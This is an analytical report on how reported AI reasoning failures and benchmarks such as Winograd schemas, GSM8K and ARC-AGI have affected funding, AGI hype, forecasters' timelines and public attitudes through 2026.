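The early failures didn't stop investors from funding AI. Neural networks were rapidly getting better at recognizing images and speech, and companies could sell those abilities whether or not a program could tell what a pronoun referred to. The later success was also less impressive than the designers had hoped, because RoBERTa had been trained on similar sentences. In a January 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense.

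### Marcus's wall

Two months later, in March 2022, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) Marcus argued that making the networks bigger would not make them reliable and that returns might already be diminishing, and again called for combining them with symbolic methods. Marcus cited, among other examples, a contest in the computer game NetHack in which symbolic programs had easily beaten neural networks.

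The timing was unlucky. In April, Google announced PaLM, a language model that solved 58% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, and OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which drew detailed pictures from written descriptions. ChatGPT followed in November. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 92% on GSM8K. By then, Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

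The title was wrong as a forecast of what neural networks would soon be able to do, but the underlying argument held up better. Models kept inventing facts, and Apple's later tests with altered school math problems suggested that high scores on GSM8K were partly misleading. Developers also gave their models symbolic tools such as code interpreters. Still, customers and investors found the new models worth paying for without perfect reliability.

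### Why some findings cool a field

One explanation for the difference is that a finding of failure cools a field when a funder requested it, the failure lasts for years, and a rival approach could be funded instead.

| Case | Did a funder ask? | How long did the failure last? | Was a rival ready? | Did the field cool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC | Yes | At least nine years | Yes, human translators | Yes |
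| *Perceptrons* | No | Until the 1980s | Yes, symbolic AI | Yes |
| Lighthill | Yes | Varied by problem | Not clearly | Yes |
| Winograd schemas | No | About seven years | No | No |
| Marcus's article | No | From weeks to years, depending on the problem | No | No |

Only ALPAC fits completely. No research funder commissioned *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert were competing with Rosenblatt's side for money, and Minsky told Olazaran that they wrote it when neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". The Winograd schemas show that a failure can last for years without cooling claims about AI, at least when the same technology is succeeding elsewhere.

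Lighthill's report fits the condition badly because there was no obvious rival. Automation and brain research were worthy uses for the money, but neither was another way to build an intelligent robot. The council could also save the money by not buying American computers. If saving money counted as a rival, the condition would explain nothing, because every funder always has that option.

A funder's request for a report may also be a result of cooling rather than its cause. Agencies that are happy with a field rarely ask an outsider whether it is worth supporting. ALPAC's sponsors were worried before it reported, and so was the council that hired Lighthill. Reports like these probably lead officials to act on private doubts and help them justify cuts.

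A simpler explanation is that a few public agencies paid for most of the research in the 1960s and 1970s, so one agency could end a project or a whole field by changing its mind. By 2022 AI companies had many investors and a growing number of paying customers, and no single reader of Marcus's article could have cut off their funding. This explanation fits all five cases better than the three conditions do, although five cases chosen for their fame can't prove it. A better test would include forgotten reports, especially critical ones that a funder commissioned and then ignored.

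On either explanation, Apple's 2025 study was unlikely to cool the field. No funder had asked for it, newer models soon solved some of its puzzles, and the symbolic methods that might have competed with language models were already reaching customers as tools inside them.

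## How can a reported failure end up raising claims about AGI?

A reported failure can raise claims about AGI by giving companies a famous test to beat. OpenAI featured its ARC-AGI scores when it announced o3 in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and some journalists treated those scores as evidence that AGI might have arrived. There is much less evidence that flawed studies lead people to ignore later warnings, or that critics strengthen belief in AGI by arguing about how far away it is.

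### When a failure becomes a target

AI systems' long failure on ARC-AGI-1 attracted prize money, corporate projects and eventually training on the test's own tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI used 75% of the test's public training tasks to train the version of o3 that set the record. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

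OpenAI announced the result in a live broadcast on December 20, 2024, after presenting scores in programming, math and science. The first was 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, according to Video Highlight's *OpenAI o3 and o3-mini*, a machine-made summary. Mark Chen of OpenAI then promised "one more surprise" and brought in Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, who presented the scores of 75.7% and 87.5%.

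Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noted that nobody had used the term "AGI" except in the benchmark's name. Kamradt apparently mentioned AGI when he described the foundation's mission, but OpenAI's staff didn't claim that o3 was AGI. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, asked "Is this AGI?" in a Fortune headline less than three hours after the broadcast began. Chollet had already written on the foundation's website that o3 wasn't AGI yet, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

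The launch of GPT-6 Astra was similar. OpenAI's announcement listed the model's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, before its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It left out Astra's 62.7% score with the plain harness and mentioned the richer harness only in a footnote. It also quoted Kamradt's praise for the model but not the foundation's statement that it wasn't AGI. The term "AGI" appeared only in the names of tests.

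Greg Brockman made the bigger claim at a press briefing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and adds that the benchmark results support some of this confidence. Its first example is the 99.9% result, compared with 48% for the average human tester. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries* points out that OpenAI stood to gain from such a declaration because it was planning to sell shares to the public, but concludes that ARC-AGI-3 gives the claim "more support than such claims usually get".

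Other journalists were more careful. Buntz (2026) put the lower score first in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Fried covered Brockman's remarks without mentioning ARC-AGI-3, and Brockman may have been thinking of Astra's work in mathematics or office software. The two launches therefore show that beating a well-known test makes AGI claims more convincing to some journalists, but not that the test led OpenAI to make the claims.

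In January 2021, Microsoft's language model DeBERTa beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI", as quoted by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Exam results, for example, are a rough guide to what students know until teachers teach only what is on the exam. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) argues that something similar happened to the first two ARC-AGI tests, because labs with a clear target and a million-dollar prize will keep optimizing until they reach it. The startup Poetiq, for instance, had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors, and scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2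 tasks. Poetiq conceded that this solver was specialized, though it described the larger system behind it as general.

The scores of Inkling 2 Small, which were high on the grid puzzles and close to zero on the games, fit Goodhart's law well.

Targets can still be useful, but they help AI in general only if the methods that reach them also work elsewhere. Chollet describes ARC-AGI as a research tool that focuses attention on unsolved problems, and after o3's success the foundation asked researchers to study the roughly 9% of public tasks that o3 had failed. Raji and colleagues criticize such benchmarks but acknowledge that modern deep learning would not have been possible without ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures. They also point out that chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through possible moves and neglect other problems.

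NVIDIA (2026) claimed to have such a method when it announced in August that AVO, an agent system running Claude Opus 5, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It described the result as "Demonstrating a Frontier-Level General-Purpose Architecture". NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up software for its graphics chips, so it hadn't designed the system just for games. But AVO scored 100% on the 25 public games, while the 30% baseline NVIDIA compared it with matches Opus 5's official score on the harder hidden games. Success at chip software and puzzle games is also weak evidence that a system is general-purpose.

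### What a score on an "AGI" test seems to mean

Someone who hears that AI went from 0.4% to 99.9% on a test with "AGI" in its name could easily conclude that it had covered most of the distance to AGI. But AI has made a similar gain on each of the three ARC-AGI tests, so such a gain on one test doesn't show that most of the distance has been covered.

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but the Muppet Grover finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Any benchmark is likewise a finite collection that somebody chose. GLUE's designers presented it, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, as a test of general language understanding. They chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues and rejected some for practical reasons, including too little room for models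 to improve. Choosing tasks with more room for improvement keeps the starting scores low, which makes later progress look bigger.

ARC-AGI has a better claim to generality than GLUE because Chollet designed it around an explicit theory that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. Raji and colleagues would expect a real test of general ability to be based on such a theory. But ARC-AGI's tasks are still only colored grids and small games.

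The same percentage can also mean different things on different tests. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which wild mushrooms to eat. A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is a percentage of the points available in a set of games, and nobody knows what fraction of the way to AGI it represents.

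The same result can look like a large or small gain depending on the starting point. When ARC Prize announced o3's score, it noted that language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Its post and the chart in OpenAI's broadcast also gave scores above 5%, and comparing o3 with those would have made its gain look smaller.

| Starting point in December 2024 | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Gain to o3's 87.5% |
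|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 82.5 points |
| o1 at high effort | 32% | 55.5 points |
| Many cheap competition programs combined | 81% | 6.5 points |

The competition programs ran on a different set of hidden tasks, so the last comparison is rough. People had evidently found ways to solve most of the test before o3, but o3 was the first language model to do it.

OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra also exaggerates a real gain. It compares Astra's 99.9% with a richer harness to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with a plain one. In an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement, an anonymous commenter called this "extremely misleading" and quoted a company estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the richer harness. With the plain harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the improvement is large either way.

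The rest of the announcement gives some idea of how general that gain was.

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Abstract reasoning | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Academic | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
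| LifeSciBench | Science and health | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Professional | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on two tests unrelated to puzzle games, which is good evidence that the progress on ARC-AGI-3 was partly general. But it barely improved on others, including the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. A reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have expected a much bigger improvement.

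The name probably makes this misunderstanding more likely. Chollet originally called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and "AGI" was added later. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that humanlike terms for AI help produce the misperceptions that hype depends on, and "AGI" could have a similar effect. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same scores, labeled "ARC-AGI-3" for one group and "ARC-3" for the other, and ask both how close AI is to human ability.

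### Do flawed studies discredit later warnings?

If a widely shared failure turns out to come from a bad test, people may take the next warning less seriously, even if it is sound. The Apple study could have had this effect, because it included unsolvable puzzles and newer models soon solved some of the others, but it isn't clear that it did. The best evidence would be later papers or posts that cite Apple's mistakes to dismiss a new failure. The criticism from June 2025 doesn't show this, because it was aimed at the study itself.

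Some later researchers responded by improving the test. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and repeated the test, and Rameshkumar and colleagues designed a new one to avoid the objections to Apple's.

Gary Marcus's career also suggests that critics don't lose their audience when a warning is badly timed. He published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" just before a run of major advances, and three years later more than 150,000 people read his post about the Apple study, though many of them may not have believed it.

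Downes (2025), in *AGI (disambiguation)*, quotes a related complaint from the writer Jasmine Sun. She thought many of the best thinkers about society and politics still saw language models as "buggy auto-complete", although AI had discovered new proteins before it could count the letters in "strawberry". People who remember only the counting failure may not prepare for more capable systems. True reports of failure could plausibly weaken caution in this way, but this is only Sun's impression, and she wrote two months before the Apple study appeared.

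### Does "not yet AGI" help to sell AGI?

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for momentum, especially when there is no product yet and investors have to keep paying. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) returned to the subject in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The Expectations Network, which brings together researchers in this field, adds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results.

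From this point of view, even a failure could help the companies that promise AGI. A score of 0.4% on an AGI test reflects poorly on today's models, but it also suggests that AGI is a definite goal and that researchers can measure how far models are from it.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason failures might do little damage to this promise. A company that promises something specific, such as insulin, can't easily recover when it doesn't deliver, but promoters of a vaguer technology can change what they promise. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "deep hype" because its promises lie so far in the future that people can hardly check them now.

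The evidence for this argument is statements by AGI's promoters, which don't show whether anyone's belief survived a failure. Parts of the promise have become easier to check since October 2025, when the Remote Labor Index began measuring how much freelance work AI agents can do well. ARC-AGI tests also make the promise less vague, because they have published rules and models can fail them.

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for a related problem. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype", often because critics exaggerate how dangerous a technology is. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Such a warning supports the manufacturers' claim that their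 software can read emotions. It also distracts from the harm inaccurate software does, for example when employers use it in hiring.

Most reports of reasoning failures are the opposite of criti-hype. Merkley assumed that the technology worked, while Marcus and Apple's researchers argued that it didn't. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* recommends that critics focus on whether AI systems work, and a well-designed reasoning test is one way to check.

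The term fits slightly better when someone accepts AGI as the goal and argues only about how far off it is. ARC Prize published o3's results under the words "AGI remains unsolved", which implies that AGI is a problem with a solution. But the foundation doesn't present itself as a critic of that goal, and it describes its mission as being "a North Star towards AGI". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* attacks the promise of AGI itself, arguing that talk of imminent AGI skews debates about what AI is doing to society. A critic with that view has little use for a test of how close AGI is.

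An accurate warning about a powerful system can sound a lot like advertising for it, so critics who try too hard to avoid criti-hype may also hold back accurate warnings. Sun wrote that many critics were so "terrified of 'critihype'" that they no longer did their job of anticipating AI's effects.

### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, which means demanding something new each time AI meets the old standard. The ARC Prize Foundation at first appears to do this, because it keeps releasing harder tests and has never called a winning model AGI.

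The charge that the ARC Prize Foundation changed its standard for AGI after o3 beat ARC-AGI-1 is mostly unfair. Chollet wrote at the time that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that the foundation had said so dozens of times that year. The foundation had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, so it didn't invent a harder test in response to o3. Chollet also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the new test, and the version OpenAI later released scored 3%.

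One statement in ARC Prize's post about GPT-6 Astra is more open to the charge. ARC Prize wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the plain harness, with which Astra had scored 62.7%. It had used this harness from the start, so the requirement wasn't new. Its argument against calling Astra AGI also didn't depend on the requirement, because it had said at launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

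In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that researchers have long meant more by AGI than high benchmark scores. He cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. The definition is good evidence that skeptics' demand for general ability isn't new. It also makes Astra's result harder to dismiss, since ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out and achieve goals in dozens of unfamiliar games.

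OpenAI has arguably made its own standard for AGI easier to meet. Its charter says AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* points out that the announcement gave no score for GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Anthropic later reported that Astra matched professionals on only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

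*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about AI's performance or abilities made without rigorous empirical or theoretical support. The 99.9% result wasn't hype by that definition, because an outside organization had measured it on hidden games. Brockman's statement about an "AGI era" was hype, at least by the standard in OpenAI's charter, even though he presented it as a personal opinion.

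## Have reasoning failures moved AGI forecasts and public expectations?

AGI forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. The forecasters who explained these changes cited programming ability, revenue and mistakes in their own forecasting models, not Apple's puzzles or low ARC-AGI scores. Several moved their dates earlier around the time ARC-AGI-3 launched, when every leading model scored below 1% on it.

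### What Metaculus users predicted

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a useful public record of AGI forecasts. It is a question on a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make one, and about 1,800 people have answered it. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, to qualify, a system has to withstand questioning by someone trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in various fields, and control a robot well enough to do something like assembling a car. The robot requirement makes this definition stricter than most definitions of AGI.

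| Date of reading | Median forecast | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 | Metaculus |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 | Metaculus |

(The Longterm Wiki is an online reference work that stores copies of the Metaculus page.)

The forecast date was three years later in February 2026 than in February 2025. The Apple study came out in that interval, but so did much other news, and two readings a year apart aren't enough to isolate the study's effect. Three years is also a modest change for this forecast. In February 2025, its middle half stretched from October 2026 to April 2038, and The Decoder describes an earlier year in which the median moved about 25 years closer, from mid-2057 to October 2031.

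The readings around ARC-AGI-3 are closer together. The forecast moved seven months earlier between late February and mid-March, and another 22 months earlier by July. If the low scores in March pushed anyone's forecast later, something else more than offset the effect.

Metaculus users also anticipated AI's later success on ARC-AGI-2. A page that the Longterm Wiki stored in early 2026 shows that 724 of them expected the best score to reach 91.4% before 2027, close to the 95.8% that GPT-6.2 eventually scored. The forecast for general AI on the same page was August 2032. So forecasters could expect AI to nearly solve the benchmark within a year and still think AGI was six years away.

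### Why the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have left a much better record because they often gave reasons. In April 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each date below is a median, the date by which the forecaster thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

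| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later within about two months of the Apple study, but they gave other reasons for doing so. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland attributes the July revision to corrections to their forecasting model and to evidence that AI tools slow programmers down ("downlift"). METR had reported that month that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Kokotajlo's August revision followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, and many users found it a smaller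 step than they had expected.

Of the failures in this record, the METR result came closest to moving a forecast. It measured how much AI helped with real programming, which matters directly to anyone who expects automated AI research to lead to AGI. Nobody's model of that process included performance on the Tower of Hanoi. But the METR finding didn't last. A later METR study found a speedup of between 4% and 20%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and METR thought even those figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

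Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. In January 2026 The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several such articles had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. A forecaster who thinks AGI might come very late will have a median well after the most likely year, even if their forecast hasn't changed. Kokotajlo did push his forecast back, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

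Forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's time horizon as the main reason. This is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which raises growth from about 4.5-fold per year to eightfold. He also lowered the horizon that an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of human work to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate.

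The reason for lowering it was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Claude Opus 4.6 was so good at writing software that an influential forecaster concluded AGI was closer, but the same model scored 0.5% in March on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on simple video games.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) collects the dates of people who have made at least two forecasts. In 2025, only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The chart rounds the forecasts to four dates and mixes definitions of AGI, so it is too rough to isolate the effect of a single month.

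The clearest revision after a reasoning test was Chollet's in September 2026, which followed GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. AI also solved a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that month, which could also explain why anyone else changed their mind. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had begun to base their forecasts on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programming, and AI companies' revenue. None of these is a puzzle test, so an ARC-AGI score, good or bad, does not directly affect their forecast.

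### What experts believed

Many AI researchers already doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI before Apple published its study in June 2025. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, released a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Apple's study can't have caused that skepticism, and people who held it had little reason to change their forecasts when reasoning models failed.

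It is too early to tell whether that answer was right, and it may never be possible, because people disagree about which techniques added since then count as scaling.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) expect AGI to arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

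The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote those years without the condition. For experts, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of the 80% chance that it happens at all.

These dates are about twenty years later than Kokotajlo's, and the definition probably accounts for part of the gap. A single occupation that AI can't do is enough to rule out AGI, much as a single missing skill is under the ARC Prize Foundation's definition. Someone could therefore expect most of the failures of 2026 to disappear and still give a late date because AI might remain unable to do a few jobs.

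The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, a few weeks after ARC-AGI-3 opened. The institute hadn't asked this AGI question before, but it repeated one from June to August 2025 about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The Apple study was new during the first round and may have lowered those ratings slightly, but faster progress over the next nine months is a simpler explanation for the rise.

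### Did people who took failures seriously forecast worse?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, AI experts did somewhat better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

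| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's score for AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters' annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' date for AI solving a famous open math problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

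Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel those first two forecasts came from, and still missed the FrontierMath score by 62 points. Todd says one mistake was underrating small gains at the bottom of a scale. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. By that reasoning, OpenAI's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.43% to 7.8% was at least as important as its later rise to 62.7%, though 7.8% looked like another failure at the time.

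Todd's headline goes too far, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an earlier survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Those forecasters expected more from 2025 than Todd later expected from 2026. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a computer-use test (forecast 60%, actual 72.6%), and Cybench, a hacking test (forecast 62%, actual 82%), but they did not generally fail to see progress coming.

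Epoch AI also found that people who expected AGI later predicted lower benchmark scores. The median prediction was already too low on some tests, so on those tests their predictions would have been further off. This is the best evidence that skeptics forecast worse, but it is indirect. The survey didn't establish why they were skeptical. They might expect AGI later because models fail puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, or because chips and electricity are scarce.

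Marcus's record is the obvious one to check, since he has given reasoning failures as much weight in public as anyone. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical advance that came in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong, but so were most others. Todd, who did not share Marcus's theory, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and the median researcher was off by almost three decades. Because the error was so widespread, it is little evidence about Marcus's method.

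Skeptics did better on other questions. Most forecasters expected no large effect from AI on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The boldest predictions overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

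Forecasters who gave weight to reasoning failures seem to have predicted the next year's test scores poorly, but they predicted reasonably well how slowly those scores would change the economy. A fair comparison would require forecasters to have written down which failures they relied on before the results came in, and almost none of them did.

### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, and its polling brackets two of the dates. It ran one of these surveys on June 9–15, 2025, the week the Apple study was spreading.

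| Date | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The margin of error is about two points, so none of these changes means much. The question is also poorly suited to detecting the effect of a failure. A person who reads that AI can't reason might become less concerned, because it won't take their job, or more concerned, because their hospital has just bought an AI system. If the study had both effects, they could cancel out.

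People's worries about AI suggest that they take its abilities for granted. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared losing jobs to AI and 56% feared becoming dependent on it for thinking. Both fears make more sense if people believe that AI works. Reports of AI failing at puzzles also didn't stop more people from using it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025.

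*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Many accepted it for administrative work, or when a person reviewed its output.

Attitudes may have begun to shift in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll conducted September 18–21. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, but a question about risk can't show whether a puzzle score influenced attitudes.

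In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought so about theirs.

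*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff surveyed had similar views of what AI can do today but disagreed about how fast it would improve. This suggests that the public doesn't expect less because it has heard about or seen more failures. Anthropic's employees have watched from the inside as several generations of models improved, and they have a financial interest in believing that this will continue. Either could explain their answers better than a difference in how much they know about AI's mistakes.

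### How people react when a machine makes a mistake

Experiments can show how seeing a failure affects a person, which polls can't. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, using information from their applications. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both and some did neither. Those who practiced or watched were also shown the right answers. All participants then chose whether the size of their cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

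About two-thirds of the people who hadn't seen the model's practice forecasts chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Those who rejected the model chose the less accurate forecaster. In the experiments with MBA students, human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to rely on themselves.

Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets on a screen. When the aid missed targets that were easy to see, people trusted it less on the hard ones too, and did worse as a result. An aid that failed only on hard targets did less damage. People might well react the same way to a model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs.

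Later work has put limits on this aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The Americans who accept medical AI with a human reviewer seem to want something similar. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore showed that people don't start out distrusting algorithms. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice. Without having seen the algorithm make a mistake, they moved 45% of the way toward advice they believed came from it, and 30% of the way toward the same advice attributed to other people.

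These findings apply only partly to people who read about a failed benchmark. Dietvorst's participants saw repeated errors in the task they were about to be paid for, and they trusted their own judgment as an alternative. Someone who reads a headline about the Tower of Hanoi sees no errors, has no money at stake and probably never wanted a model's help with the puzzle. The experiments also measured whether people would use a particular model, whereas an AGI forecast is about models that don't exist yet, so a person can sensibly stop trusting today's chatbot with their accounts and still expect AGI by 2035.

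Improvement over time may matter more than any of this. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) had people take advice from a human or an algorithm that made errors. Once people were familiar with their adviser, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but this difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with practice. Someone who followed ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 saw that kind of improvement over six months, while someone who read nothing after a June 2025 article about the Apple study missed it.
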